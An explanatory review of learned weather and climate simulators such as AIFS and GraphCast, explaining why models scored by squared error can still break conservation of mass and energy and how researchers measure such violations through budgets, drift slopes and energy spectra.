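# Physical consistency in learned simulators: how accurate predictions can hide broken conservation laws

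## What is a learned simulator, and what must it conserve?

A learned simulator is a neural network trained on examples to predict how a physical system will change. Researchers have built them for the atmosphere and the climate, for fluids, for the atoms in a molecule and, more loosely, for the scenes in a video. For a conventional simulator, people write down the equations of motion and a computer solves them in small steps. A learned simulator that imitates an existing equation-based model is usually called an emulator. In weather forecasting, learned simulators now rival conventional ones with a fraction of the computation, according to a review by Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*.

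The usual scores measure how close each predicted number is to the correct one. They don't measure physical consistency, which means that the numbers in a forecast also obey the rules that relate them in nature, such as the rule that air does not appear from nowhere. An equation solver has many of these rules written into it, but a learned simulator has only what it learned from its data, unless its designers build in more.

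### State, time step, rollout and training

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a learned simulator, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), operationally since February 2025, alongside its equation-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). It put a second version of AIFS into service on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how version 1.1 works.

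The model's state is a long list of numbers describing the atmosphere at one moment. At each point of a grid with a spacing of about a quarter of a degree (some 28 km at the equator), it includes temperature, humidity, two components of the wind and the geopotential, which is essentially the height of a pressure surface. Meteorologists label altitude by pressure, and AIFS stores these quantities at 13 pressure levels, from 1000 hPa near the ground to 50 hPa in the stratosphere. It also stores surface fields such as surface pressure and soil moisture. *GraphCast* (2022), an earlier model from Google DeepMind, predicts hundreds of variables at the same spacing, ten days ahead, in under a minute.

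The network advances the state by a fixed time step, six hours in AIFS. Beucler and colleagues write the step of a typical model as

x(t+Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t−Δt), …)

where x is the state, Δt the time step and f the neural network. The network computes a change, and the model adds that change to the current state. To look further ahead, the model takes its own output as its next input. This is a rollout, and a ten-day AIFS forecast is a rollout of 40 steps. No fresh observation enters after the start, so whatever the network gets slightly wrong at noon is part of the weather from which it starts at six.

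AIFS learned f mainly from ERA5, a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather from observations and a physics-based model. The network received two ERA5 states six hours apart, from 1979 to 2022, and predicted the next one. Training adjusted the network's parameters 260,000 times to reduce a weighted average of the squared differences between prediction and ERA5 across all variables and points. A second phase trained the network on rollouts of up to 72 hours, using ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather.

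The developers chose the weights by experiment, giving geopotential a weight of 12 and total precipitation 0.025. The usual score for a finished model is the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of a similar average. It has no term for the total mass or energy of the air.

### Four kinds of requirement

A conservation law says that a total cannot change without a cause that one can point to. For any region and any conserved quantity Q,

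dQ/dt = inflow − outflow + sources

with sinks counted as negative sources. Laid out as an account, with the change on one side and its causes on the other, the equation is a budget. The budget closes if the two sides agree. If a total creeps steadily up or down during a rollout and nothing on the right-hand side explains it, the model has a drift. Nature keeps some of its rules exactly and others only roughly, and a fair test of a simulator has to take account of which is which.

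The mass of dry air, meaning everything in the air except water, is the strictest case. On the timescales of a simulation, none of it passes through the top of the atmosphere or the ground, so for the globe as a whole every term on the right is zero and the total must stay constant. *ACE* (2023), the paper on the AI2 Climate Emulator, uses this as a test. *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (Sha, Schreck and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 5.13 × 10¹⁸ kg for the total. Surface pressure is in effect the weight of the air overhead, so anyone can check a forecast by averaging its surface pressure over the globe, subtracting the part due to water, and seeing whether the result changes over time.

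Water and energy flow into and out of the atmosphere. Evaporation adds water and precipitation removes it, each at about 3 mm a day averaged over the globe. In the climate models that Irving, Hobbs and colleagues (2021) analysed in *A Mass and Energy Conservation Analysis of Drift in the CMIP6 Ensemble*, the atmosphere holds roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁶ kg of water vapour, equivalent to a layer of liquid about 24 mm deep over the Earth's surface. At these rates, the vapour is replaced about every eight days. Its total mass can change only by the difference between evaporation and precipitation.

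Energy enters and leaves the atmosphere as radiation at the top, and as radiation, heat and evaporated water at the surface. Within the atmosphere, it constantly changes form among heat, the potential energy of air at height, the kinetic energy of wind, and the latent heat that vapour releases when it condenses. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a violation of energy conservation, in which the wind speeds up without a compensating change in temperature or pressure.

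A balance relation is looser. It is a near-equality between different variables that holds because two forces almost cancel. In geostrophic balance, which applies away from the equator, the force pushing air from high to low pressure nearly offsets the Coriolis force, the sideways deflection caused by the Earth's rotation. Large-scale winds therefore blow almost along the lines of equal pressure, and faster where the lines are closer together. Hydrostatic balance is between the weight of the air and the upward pressure force, and it ties the thickness of a layer to its temperature. If the air between the 850 and 500 hPa surfaces warms by one degree, the two surfaces must move apart by about 16 metres. Real weather departs from both relations, especially in storms, so Kasteleyn and colleagues ask a model for about as much imbalance as ERA5 has, rather than perfect balance.

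The simplest requirement is that predicted values stay within physical bounds. Rain cannot be negative, and convective rain cannot exceed total rain. The pre-operational AIFS often broke both rules, and version 1.1 prevents this with a final layer in the network. Moldovan and colleagues did not consider mass or energy conservation in that work, and a forecast can respect every bound and still lose water. Enforcing a bound can even violate conservation. Setting a negative humidity to zero adds water, and *Reconciling and improving formulations for thermodynamics and conservation principles* (Lauritzen, 2022) lists such mass "clipping" among the sources of energy error in conventional climate models.

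### Global and local conservation

The same law applies to one column of air and to the whole planet, but a single column's inflow and outflow include what the wind carries to and from neighboring columns. When all the columns are added up, these exchanges cancel, because what leaves one enters another. Only the exchanges at the top of the atmosphere and at the ground remain, so the global total is easy to check. However, the total doesn't show where anything is. If a model puts 10 mm too much rain on a valley in Spain and 10 mm too little on a valley of the same size in Turkey, both flood forecasts are wrong, but the global water budget still balances exactly.

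Local conservation is a stronger requirement than global conservation. If every cell's budget closes exactly, and the amount leaving one cell equals the amount entering its neighbour, the global budget also closes. Near-closure in each cell does not guarantee near-closure globally, because errors that are small relative to a tropical downpour may not cancel when summed. In a test of the AI2 emulator, *ACE* reports that moisture nearly balanced in individual columns from one step to the next. The global budget was off by less than 0.1 mm a day for most of the simulation and by as much as 0.4 mm a day at times, compared with typical rainfall of 3 mm a day.

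Lauritzen points out that in models with a fixed pressure at the top, the values that modellers sum to get total energy are not the energy of the air at each place. An integration by parts has regrouped the potential energy within each column, though the sum is still correct. The resulting conservation equation holds for the globe but not for a single parcel of air.

### How conventional solvers conserve

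The cleanest way to conserve a quantity is to compute how much of it flows between cells and update their contents from those flows. The solver computes the flux through each face that two cells share, subtracts it from one cell and adds the same amount to the other, so the total stays the same even if the flux is badly estimated. *Large-eddy simulations with ClimateMachine* (2021) describes a one-hour simulation of a rising bubble of warm, moist air in which total mass and energy changed by about one part in 10¹⁵, which is rounding error.

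Such guarantees cover only the quantities the designers put into this form. In a domain with reflecting walls, the solver in *A Global Non-Hydrostatic Atmospheric Model* (2020) conserves mass and energy exactly, but not momentum. On a sphere, it cannot guarantee conservation of angular momentum because it solves equations for ordinary momentum.

Energy takes more work in a solver that does not carry it as a variable. One approach, discussed in *Entropy and energy conservation for thermal atmospheric dynamics* (2023), starts from equations of the form dx/dt = J∇H. Here H is the energy, ∇H says how the energy responds to each part of the state, and J is skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose equals its negative. A skew-symmetric operator always returns a vector at right angles to the one it receives, so

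dH/dt = ∇H · J∇H = 0

and a solver that preserves the skew symmetry on its grid preserves this result too. The time step can still spoil it. Take a frictionless oscillator with unit mass and unit frequency. A plain forward step of length Δt multiplies its energy by 1 + Δt² every time, however exact the forces. The implicit midpoint rule, which evaluates the forces halfway between the old state and the new one, leaves the energy unchanged.

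Weather centres often give up exact conservation for speed. ECMWF's IFS uses a semi-Lagrangian scheme, which traces the air at each grid point back to where it was one step earlier and interpolates the values there. The scheme doesn't compute fluxes between cells, so it doesn't guarantee that the total is conserved. Temperton, in *Conservation issues*, describes the usual remedy, a global fixer, which computes the gain or loss after each step and adjusts the field to cancel it. Spreading the adjustment evenly is simplest, but Temperton prefers to put it where the gradients are steep and the interpolation has most likely erred, and admits that such fixes are "somewhat arbitrary".

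Fixers can be crude and still work. The climate model in *The ARP-GEM1 Global Atmosphere Model. Part I* (2024) rescales its surface pressure at every step to keep the total mass of dry air at its initial value, but it typically recomputes the correction factor only once every 24 steps because global sums are slow to compute.

Conventional models still don't conserve water and energy exactly. Kasteleyn and colleagues found that over ten-day forecasts the IFS lost water at about 0.1 percent a day relative to ERA5, and a little energy as well. They regard this as normal for a system whose developers prioritise short-range accuracy. Such errors matter more in climate models. Lauritzen puts the energy error of the fluid solver alone at 0.1 to 1 watt per square metre for grids of about one degree. Differences in how the fluid solver and the code for clouds and rain define energy can add another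 0.5. For comparison, Irving and colleagues cite estimates of only 0.4 to 1.0 watts per square metre for the Earth's present energy imbalance, the surplus that is heating the planet. Lauritzen, Kevlahan and colleagues (2022) say the energy budget is hard to close without "ad hoc fixers", and some of the errors they describe do not generally shrink on a finer grid.

Irving and colleagues examined the models in CMIP6, the sixth round of the international climate model comparison. In ACCESS-CM2, which they treat as typical, 0.37 watts per square metre of energy entered at the top of the atmosphere, but the ocean, where nearly all of it should end up, absorbed only 0.18. None of the models closed its atmospheric moisture budget, even after the researchers subtracted the drift.

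The most commonly used version of ERA5 also does not strictly conserve mass or energy, as Sha and colleagues note, so a network trained on it learns from data that already contain small violations. The fair comparison for a learned simulator is therefore a conventional model with its own conservation errors, since most of the field has never achieved exact conservation.

People who rely on simulators care about physical consistency because they use the outputs together. Oceanographers, for example, infer how much heat currents carry from the heat crossing the sea surface and the heat stored in the ocean. If a model spuriously gains or loses heat between the two, the inference is invalid, and some studies exclude such models. Forecasters have also begun to give consistency some weight. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, ECMWF accepts lower scores in some areas, with the largest losses in the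 Arctic, and justifies the new version by its additional variables and better physical consistency.

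## How can a simulator with low error break a conservation law?

AIFS learned from 44 years of ERA5, or about 64,000 atmospheric states, all with almost the same mass of dry air. A network can fail to learn this regularity and still score well, because extra or missing air hardly changes the score. For some quantities, especially kinetic energy, the forecast with the lowest expected error breaks the conservation law. A bias too small to notice in one step can also grow over a rollout far longer than any in training.

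### A uniform error hardly changes the score

Suppose that a forecast of surface pressure has an RMSE of 1 hPa, and that its errors average to zero over the globe. Now add 0.1 hPa everywhere. If e is the original error at some point, the new squared error there is

(e + 0.1)² = e² + 0.2e + 0.01

The middle term vanishes in the global average because e averages to zero, so the new RMSE is √(1 + 0.01), or about 1.005 hPa, which is half a percent worse.

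In *The Mass of the Atmosphere*, Trenberth and Smith calculate that each hPa of global mean surface pressure corresponds to 5.22 × 10¹⁵ kg of air, so the forecast's extra 0.1 hPa is about 5 × 10¹⁴ kg, a ten-thousandth of the atmosphere. They estimate that the real mass of dry air stays constant to within the equivalent of 0.01 hPa. The total including water vapour varies more. During the strong El Niños of 1982–83 and 1997–98, extra vapour raised the global mean pressure by about 0.1 hPa for several months. The forecast's error is as large as that rise, but the added mass has no physical source.

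In real forecasts, a conservation error is even harder to detect from the RMSE. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (Zhdanov, Lucic and colleagues, 2026) lists pressure errors for six learned weather models. Their RMSE is 0.4 to 0.6 hPa after one day and 5.4 to 7.4 hPa after ten. If the RMSE is 6 hPa, an extra 0.1 hPa everywhere raises it by less than 0.001 hPa.

A simulator with low error can break a conservation law because an error in one global total adds almost nothing to an average over very many predicted numbers. GraphCast, for example, predicts about 86 million numbers at each step, according to *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025), and the conservation of dry air is a single equation relating some of them.

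Training has the same weakness, because it minimises a similar average, known as the loss. An adjustment to the network could cut the scattered part of the pressure error from 1 to 0.99 hPa but introduce a uniform error of 0.1 hPa. The RMSE would fall to 0.995 hPa, so the adjustment would count as an improvement. *Learning Under Laws* (Singha, 2025) describes this geometrically. The states that obey the laws form a thin surface in the space of all possible network outputs. The loss doesn't include the laws, so a training step can lower the loss while moving the output off the surface.

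Removing the uniform error would lower the loss only slightly, so training would eventually remove it too, given unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. But correcting almost any other error lowers the loss more. The data also conserve dry air only approximately. In ERA-40, a predecessor of ERA5, Trenberth and Smith found that the monthly mass of dry air varied by the equivalent of 0.065 hPa even in the well-observed years after 1979.

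Learned models can also violate physical bounds for a similar reason. When no rain falls, squared error penalizes forecasts of −0.1 mm and +0.1 mm equally, even though negative rainfall is impossible. *Stop using root-mean-square error as a precipitation target!* (2025) attributes negative rainfall in learned models to this assumption that errors are symmetric.

### The forecast with the lowest error is an average

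So far the violation has only been cheap. For kinetic energy, squared error rewards it.

The atmosphere is chaotic, so even a very good picture of today's weather leaves many possibilities for next week's. Let Y stand for the possible outcomes, M for their average, f for a single forecast, and E for averaging over the outcomes. Then

E|f − Y|² = |f − M|² + E|Y − M|²

The cross term drops out because Y − M averages to zero. Only the first term on the right depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when f = M. The forecast with the least expected squared error is therefore the conditional mean, the average of everything that might happen. This holds for any architecture and any positive weights on the variables, so the unequal weights in AIFS's training don't change the target.

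Whether a conserved total survives the averaging depends on its formula. The mass of the air is a weighted sum of surface pressures, and the sum of an average equals the average of the sums. If every possible outcome contains the same mass of air, so does M. Kinetic energy depends on the square of the wind v, and for squares

average of v² = (average of v)² + variance of v

The averaged wind therefore has less kinetic energy than the outcomes have on average. The difference is half the variance in wind velocity for each kilogram of air.

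Two cells each hold a kilogram of air. A wind of 20 m/s will blow in one cell while the other stays calm, and each cell is equally likely to be the windy one. The total kinetic energy will be 200 joules either way. The table compares three forecasts.

| Forecast for the two cells (m/s) | Sum of winds (m/s) | Kinetic energy (J) | Squared error in the two outcomes | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
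| 10 and 10 | 20 | 100 | 200 or 200 | 200 |
| 20 and 0 | 20 | 200 | 0 or 800 | 400 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 or 400 | 400 |

The forecast of 10 and 10 has the best expected score and the right sum, but half the kinetic energy is missing. In a real atmosphere, wind that dies down warms the air. The forecast temperature is just the average of the possible temperatures, so it includes no extra heat to balance the loss, and total energy is not conserved.

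The table also shows what meteorologists call the double penalty. A forecaster who picks the wrong cell gets a penalty of 400 for missing the wind where it blew and another 400 for predicting wind where there was none. Forecasting no wind at all gives an average penalty no higher than picking a cell does. The double penalty has long been a nuisance for forecasters comparing models, and it also means that training a network on squared error pushes it toward smoother forecasts. Subich and colleagues give the example of Eunice, a winter storm in February 2022 whose strength GraphCast underpredicted three and a half days ahead.

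Small features suffer most. Picture a wave pattern with amplitude A and ℓ crests around the globe, which the forecast misplaces by an angle Δθ. According to Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, its mean squared error is

A²[1 − cos(ℓΔθ)]

By this formula, a misplacement of 50 km produces about 1,300 times as much error for a pattern with 200 crests, 200 km apart, as for a planetary wave with five. The paper gives 1,600 because it uses a small-angle approximation. Leaving the pattern out altogether produces an error of A²/2, which is smaller than the error from misplacing it by more than a sixth of a wavelength. The paper's rule of thumb sets a looser limit of half a wavelength.

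Subich and colleagues derive how much smoothing to expect at each scale. Let the true pattern have a typical amplitude of 1, the forecast an amplitude of σ, and let their correlation be ρ. The expected squared error is

σ² + 1 − 2σρ

and it is smallest when σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.7, the best amplitude is also 0.7, which leaves 49 percent of the energy and an error of 0.51. A forecast with the full amplitude has an error of 0.60, so a modeller who insists on realistic energy must accept a worse score. Garg and colleagues prove the general result, which is that the energy missing at any scale equals the variance that nobody could have predicted at that scale from the starting state. The shortfall therefore grows with lead time and spreads from small scales to larger ones.

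Networks behave this way in practice. Subich and colleagues tracked temperature patterns with a wavelength of about 400 km while training a coarse version of GraphCast, and after the first adjustments the amplitude stayed close to the correlation. They then continued training a finished GraphCast with a loss that scores amplitude and correlation separately, and the smallest wavelength at which its forecasts kept realistic variation fell from 1,250 km to 160 km. Garg and colleagues compared ten models and found that all seven trained on squared error lost energy at small scales, while the three trained on other losses kept it. They acknowledge that the models also differ in their data and training schedules. The GraphCast experiment is better evidence that the loss is responsible, because the architecture stayed the same.

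Averaging does little damage to physical rules that are nearly linear, such as hydrostatic and geostrophic balance. An average of balanced states is itself balanced, and is likely to show less imbalance than real weather does. Averaging causes larger errors in rules that involve products, such as the flow of water vapour, which is wind times humidity. Suppose the air over a coast is equally likely to be windy and moist, at 20 m/s with 12 grams of vapour per kilogram, or calm and dry, at 0 m/s with 4 grams. The average flow is 120 in these units, but the averaged forecast of 10 m/s and 8 grams gives 80. The forecast can have the right total of water and still imply the wrong transport, in which case the budgets of individual columns don't close.

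### Small biases add up over a rollout

Suppose a network adds 0.0025 hPa too much air, averaged over the globe, in every six-hour step. If its one-step RMSE is 0.5 hPa, the bias raises that score by about one part in 80,000, too little to notice. Over a ten-day forecast of 40 steps, the excess grows to 0.1 hPa, as in the earlier example. After a year, or 1,460 steps, it reaches 3.65 hPa, which is about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ kg of air, more than the mass of all the water vapour in the atmosphere.

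Random errors are less of a problem because they partly cancel. If each step's error in the total were 0.0025 hPa with a random sign, the typical accumulated error after n steps would be √n times that amount, or about 0.1 hPa after a year, whereas the error from a constant bias would grow in proportion to n.

Errors in the weather pattern eventually stop growing, because two unrelated but realistic weather maps can differ only so much. The error in a total, such as the mass of air, can keep growing unless the network has learned to correct it. The network may not have learned this, because the training data contain no atmosphere with 3 hPa too much air, and correlations in the data may not hold in such an atmosphere.

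Training on longer rollouts helps only partly. The training rollouts for GraphCast and AIFS lasted up to 72 hours, or 12 steps. After 12 steps, the bias in this example is 0.03 hPa. If the RMSE by then is 1 hPa, the bias accounts for less than 0.0005 hPa of it. Longer training rollouts also make the smoothing worse if the loss is squared error, because the weather is less predictable on the third day than after six hours. Subich and colleagues found that GraphCast's longer forecasts lost amplitude as its training rollouts lengthened.

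### Spectral bias and the search for a single cause

In some rollouts, values grow without limit. *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics* (2022) noted that a model can get the long-run statistics wrong whether or not it loses short-term accuracy. In *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023) proposed spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn large-scale patterns and neglect small ones, as a universal cause.

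Training changes each parameter in proportion to the gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to that parameter. For a simple network with one hidden layer, the part of the gradient that comes from patterns with wavenumber k (a large k means a short wavelength) is roughly proportional to

A(k) · exp(−|πk/2w|)

where A(k) is the size of the remaining error at that scale and w is one of the network's weights. The exponential factor shrinks quickly as k grows. A(k) is small there as well, because small eddies carry little of the energy. In the simplified atmosphere that they used for testing, with two layers of air and a jet stream, the largest scales had about a million times the power of the smallest. Once a network has learned the large scales, its training almost stops.

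Small errors grow in a turbulent flow because motions of different sizes interact. An error in the small eddies alters the larger ones within a few steps, and the forecast then blurs or blows up. One network predicted a two-layer atmosphere well at first but produced unphysical values after about 100 days. The usual scores did not reveal the problem in advance because they mostly reflect the large scales.

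Their remedy had three parts. The first, a penalty on small-scale errors, gave the network the correct energy spectrum (the distribution of energy over spatial scales) after one step, but with this penalty alone the RMSE grew faster than before. Adding a more accurate time-stepping scheme kept the forecast usable for about 30 days, but it was unphysical by day 60. The forecast remained stable only when they also readjusted the network every two days of the rollout to restore the average spectrum of the training data. One such run stayed stable for 300,000 simulated days.

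Later work has narrowed the theory. Chattopadhyay and colleagues noted that GraphCast didn't fit it, because its small-scale error stayed constant while the rollout went wrong. Garg and colleagues found that ten current models, with one partial exception, reproduced ERA5's spectrum closely after one day, whereas Chattopadhyay and colleagues had held that all deep networks fail to learn small scales. Garg and colleagues also found that the spectral power the models lost later depended on the loss function used in training.

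Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues ran eight weather models for two simulated years in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026). Four, including Microsoft's Aurora, never blew up, while AIFS, GraphCast and two others blew up in at least some variables. In AIFS and GraphCast, the blow-up began with too much energy at small scales and spread to larger ones. The stable models mostly had no such excess, and Aurora removed noise that the researchers added to its input. This supports the part of the older theory that links excess small-scale energy to blow-up, but models with too little small-scale energy can still run stably for years.

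They also retrained small versions of two of the stable models, changing one design choice at a time. In one test they removed the skip connections, which carry information past some of the network's layers. The one-step loss rose by only about 5 percent in one model and 11 percent in the other, but both stopped producing a realistic seasonal cycle. In another test they had the networks predict the change in the state, as AIFS and GraphCast do, instead of the next state. The small Aurora blew up after 72 days, while the other model improved. No single cause explains these results, and the one-step error predicted all of them poorly.

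A simulator can also be stable without obeying a conservation law. Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora and AIFS a January atmosphere labelled with a June date. Within days, both models were producing June weather. In nature that warming takes months of sunshine, so the heat in the simulation had no physical source. Aurora also produced realistic weather when the starting fields came from a picture of a cat. A model like this may well keep its totals near normal for years, but it does so by returning to a learned climate, without accounting for what flows in and out.

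### What probabilistic training changes

If averaging causes the loss of energy, an obvious remedy is to have the network predict one possible outcome at a time. Many recent models do this and produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts from the same starting state. One way to train them is with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a single number, the CRPS is the average distance between the members and the actual value, minus half the average distance between members. Lower scores are better, so the second term favors ensembles whose members differ from one another.

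In the two-cell example, suppose half of a large ensemble forecasts 20 and 0, and the other half forecasts 0 and 20. In each cell, the members are on average 10 m/s from the outcome and 10 m/s from one another, so the CRPS is 10 − 5 = 5. If every member forecasts 10 and 10, there is no difference between members, and the CRPS is 10. So the first ensemble, whose members each have the full 200 joules, now scores better. Averaging its members afterwards brings the smoothing back.

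In another ensemble, half the members forecast 20 in both cells and the other half forecast 0 in both. Each cell has the same mixture of twenties and zeros as before, so its score is again 5. But the winds in each member add up to 40 or 0 when they should add up to 20. If the numbers stood for a parcel of air that must be in one cell or the other, half the members would have created air and half would have destroyed it. A CRPS computed point by point does not test how values at different points relate, which is what a conservation law constrains.

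Zhdanov and colleagues trained their weather model, MOSAIC, on a CRPS averaged over grid points. Its ensemble members have almost exactly the right energy at small scales, but its global mean sea-level pressure, a rough stand-in for the mass of the air, drifts downward. Across more than 34,000 ten-day forecasts, it had fallen on average by 0.008 hPa after one day, 0.042 after five and 0.086 after ten. They conclude that the model neither creates nor destroys mass systematically. The drift is small, at 0.009 percent after ten days, and individual forecasts scatter around it by about 0.19 hPa. However, the drift grows almost exactly in proportion to time, as it would if every step had the same bias. The RMSE of the ten-day pressure forecast is 5.8 hPa, and removing the drift entirely would reduce it by less than 0.001 hPa.

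Diffusion models, the other common kind, start from random noise and remove it in stages, and each new sample of noise gives a different forecast. A perfect diffusion model would learn which combinations of values occur together, so every sample would obey any law that all the training data obey, but a real one learns these combinations only approximately. Training typically minimises the squared error in removing the noise, and an error in a global total again adds almost nothing to that. *WIND* (2026), which describes a diffusion model of the atmosphere, therefore adds the constraint that the mass of dry air stays constant.

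Sampling alone doesn't stop errors from building up either. Lehmann and colleagues noticed that a version of AIFS trained on CRPS blew up earlier than the ordinary one. At least one result points the other way. *Long-term stability and generalization of observationally-constrained stochastic data-driven models for geophysical turbulence* (2022) reports that, in a test on a simplified two-layer atmosphere, a generative network ran for a long time without drifting and made better short-term forecasts than a comparable deterministic network.

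## How are violations measured?

Conservation errors barely affect RMSE, so researchers measure them separately. They compute a total, a spectrum or a residual from the forecast and compare it with what a physical law requires, or with the same quantity in a reference dataset. Kasteleyn and colleagues collected nine such measures in PhysMetrics.Weather, published in June 2026, and applied them to archived ten-day forecasts, one for each day of 2020. Most of the definitions below are theirs. Several of the measures can give a bad forecast a good score or a good forecast a bad one.

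### Totals of air, water and energy

Surface pressure p_s divided by gravity g is the mass of air above each square metre, about 10,040 kg at 985 hPa. Subtracting the water vapour W leaves the dry air. W is the sum of the specific humidity q (the fraction of the air's mass that is vapour) from the top of the atmosphere to the ground:

W = (1/g) ∫ q dp

M_d = Σ A (p_s/g − W)

The second sum runs over all grid cells, and A is the area of each cell, which shrinks toward the poles on a latitude–longitude grid. The total water, M_w, is the sum of A × W. The total energy is

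E = Σ A (1/g) ∫ [c_p T + Φ_s + L_v q + ½(u² + v²)] dp

The four terms are heat, potential energy, latent heat and the wind's kinetic energy. T is the temperature, c_p the heat capacity of air at constant pressure, Φ_s the geopotential of the ground, L_v the latent heat of vaporisation, and u and v the two components of the wind.

*FlowCast-ODE* (2025), which describes a learned weather model with hourly forecasts, uses a different energy formula, with the heat capacity at constant volume and the geopotential of the air itself. In an air column in hydrostatic balance, the heat and potential terms have the same total in both formulas. Combining the heat capacity at constant pressure (c_p) with the geopotential of the air would count part of the energy twice.

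The terms differ greatly in size. At 250 K the heat term is about 251,000 joules per kilogram, while the kinetic energy of a 17 m/s wind is about 145 joules per kilogram. If smoothing removed a tenth of a forecast's kinetic energy, the total would change by less than 0.01 percent, so this measure barely detects the smoothing that squared error causes.

### Drift as a fitted slope

To measure drift, Kasteleyn and colleagues fit a straight line to the total over the forecast and divide its slope m by the starting value:

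δ = 100 × m / M(t₀) percent per day

The drift in total dry air mass should be zero. Even a drift of 0.003 percent a day adds about 0.03 hPa to surface pressure each day, or 0.3 hPa over ten days.

Total water and energy change with the weather and the seasons, so the measure for each is the forecast's drift minus the drift of a reference, usually ERA5, over the same days. If ERA5's water rises by 0.10 percent a day, a forecast whose water rises at the same rate scores zero, and one whose water stays constant scores −0.10.

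It is hard to tell from a percentage whether a violation is large. A water error of 0.1 percent a day is 0.024 mm, less than a hundredth of average daily rainfall, while an energy error of 0.01 percent a day is about 3 watts per square metre, several times the surplus that is heating the planet.

A slope also doesn't show the shape of the curve. Sha and colleagues ran a version of FuXi, a learned weather model from Fudan University, whose dry air decreased for three days and then increased until day 15. A line fitted through a dip and a recovery can be nearly flat. Over short periods, the slope is also unreliable because the daily cycle and small differences in the starting state dominate it. After 12 hours, the water drift of ECMWF's IFS was −0.20 percent a day relative to ERA5 but −0.06 percent relative to ECMWF's own operational analysis. After ten days, the two figures were nearly identical.

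### Budget tests

Comparing a total with ERA5 shows whether the total follows the reference, but not whether anything in the forecast explains the change. Sha and colleagues test the explanation directly. For energy, they compute the residual

ε = R_T − F_S − dE/dt

where R_T is the net radiation entering at the top of the atmosphere and F_S the net energy passing from the air into the surface. If 5 watts per square metre enter at the top and 3 leave at the bottom, the air must store 2. If the forecast's stored energy instead rises by 2.8, the residual is −0.8. For water, the corresponding residual is evaporation minus precipitation minus the change in the water stored. The good value is zero in both cases, and no reference is needed.

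This test requires a model to predict the fluxes, and many weather models don't. Kasteleyn and colleagues could not run it because their archive lacks evaporation for some models and precipitation for others. The fluxes must also be averages over the whole time step, since the sunlight at noon differs from the average from noon to six. *ACE2* (2024), which presents the second version of the AI2 Climate Emulator, therefore averages every flux in its data over the six-hour step so that the budgets can be checked exactly.

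A closed budget shows only that the predicted fluxes agree with the predicted state. A forecast with 4 mm of rain and 4 mm of evaporation a day passes, although each should be about 3 mm. Violations that cancel in the global sum need a local test, such as one based on the continuity equation,

∂ω/∂p = −∇·v

where ω is the vertical velocity, measured as the rate at which the pressure of a moving parcel changes, and ∇·v is the rate at which the horizontal wind spreads apart. Wherever air flows together, it has to rise or sink. Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, included this test in their study of Bris, a regional model from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, by looking at whether the two sides mirrored each other. Even conventional models show some mismatch, partly because of the coarse levels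 on which the fields are stored.

Benchmarks for learned equation solvers, which predict fluids and waves in a small simulated domain, use a simpler measure. *PDEBENCH* (2022) defines a conserved-quantity error,

cRMSE = ‖Σ u_pred − Σ u_true‖ / N

where each sum runs over the grid and N is the number of grid points. *AutoPDEBench* (2026) scores the error in total mass for the advection equation, which describes a substance carried along by a flow, but without dividing by N. If every value on a grid of 128 × 128 points is 0.001 too high, the first score is 0.001 and the second about 16, so the two can't be compared. Both are zero if half the values are 0.001 too high and the other half 0.001 too low. The error also says something about conservation only for a variable whose sum the equation conserves. In a gas, the sum of the density qualifies, but the sum of the velocity doesn't, because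 the conserved quantity is momentum.

### The energy spectrum

A spectrum can reveal the smoothing that the totals miss. Kasteleyn and colleagues take the wind at 500 hPa, about halfway up the atmosphere by mass, and split it into wave patterns on the sphere. The energy at wavenumber k, which corresponds to a wavelength of about 40,000 km divided by k, is

E(k) = ½ Σ (|û|² + |v̂|²)

where û and v̂ are the amplitudes of the two wind components, and the sum covers all patterns with that wavenumber. They compute three measures from it.

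The effective resolution is the wavelength at which the forecast's energy falls below half of the reference's and stays there for five wavenumbers in a row. The best possible value depends on the grid. It is 111.5 km for the quarter-degree models tested and 315 km for NeuralGCM, Google's hybrid of an equation solver and neural networks, which has a coarser grid.

The spectral residual is the RMSE of the logarithm of the spectrum. Without the logarithm, planetary waves would dominate it, because they have thousands of times the energy of small eddies.

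For the spectral divergence, each spectrum is first divided by its own sum, so that it becomes a distribution P(k). The divergence is then the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, the amount of energy that would have to move multiplied by how far:

Σ_k |Σ_{j≤k} P_ref(j) − Σ_{j≤k} P_pred(j)|

If one percent of the energy is at wavenumber 10 when it should be at 100, the divergence is 0.01 × 90 = 0.9. Zero is the best value for both the residual and the divergence, but they detect different errors. A forecast with 40 percent of the correct energy at every scale has a divergence of zero because its energy distribution has the right shape, but its residual is 0.92 in natural logarithms.

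"Spectral divergence" also refers to other formulas. *ChaosBench* (2024), from which Kasteleyn and colleagues adapted the idea, treats the map as a flat image and uses only the highest wavenumbers. *DAMBench* (2025) also keeps only high frequencies, but it uses relative entropy, which does not measure how far the energy has moved across the spectrum. Values from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared.

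The effective resolution depends heavily on its threshold. If a forecast must keep half the energy, NeuralGCM resolves 315 km after ten days, and Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, resolves 520 km. If it must keep 90 percent, the figures are 2,502 and 1,668 km, which reverses the order. Kasteleyn and colleagues chose one half partly because the stricter threshold ranked NeuralGCM below models they consider blurrier, so the ranking at that threshold is not independent evidence that NeuralGCM is sharper. The number of consecutive wavenumbers hardly mattered.

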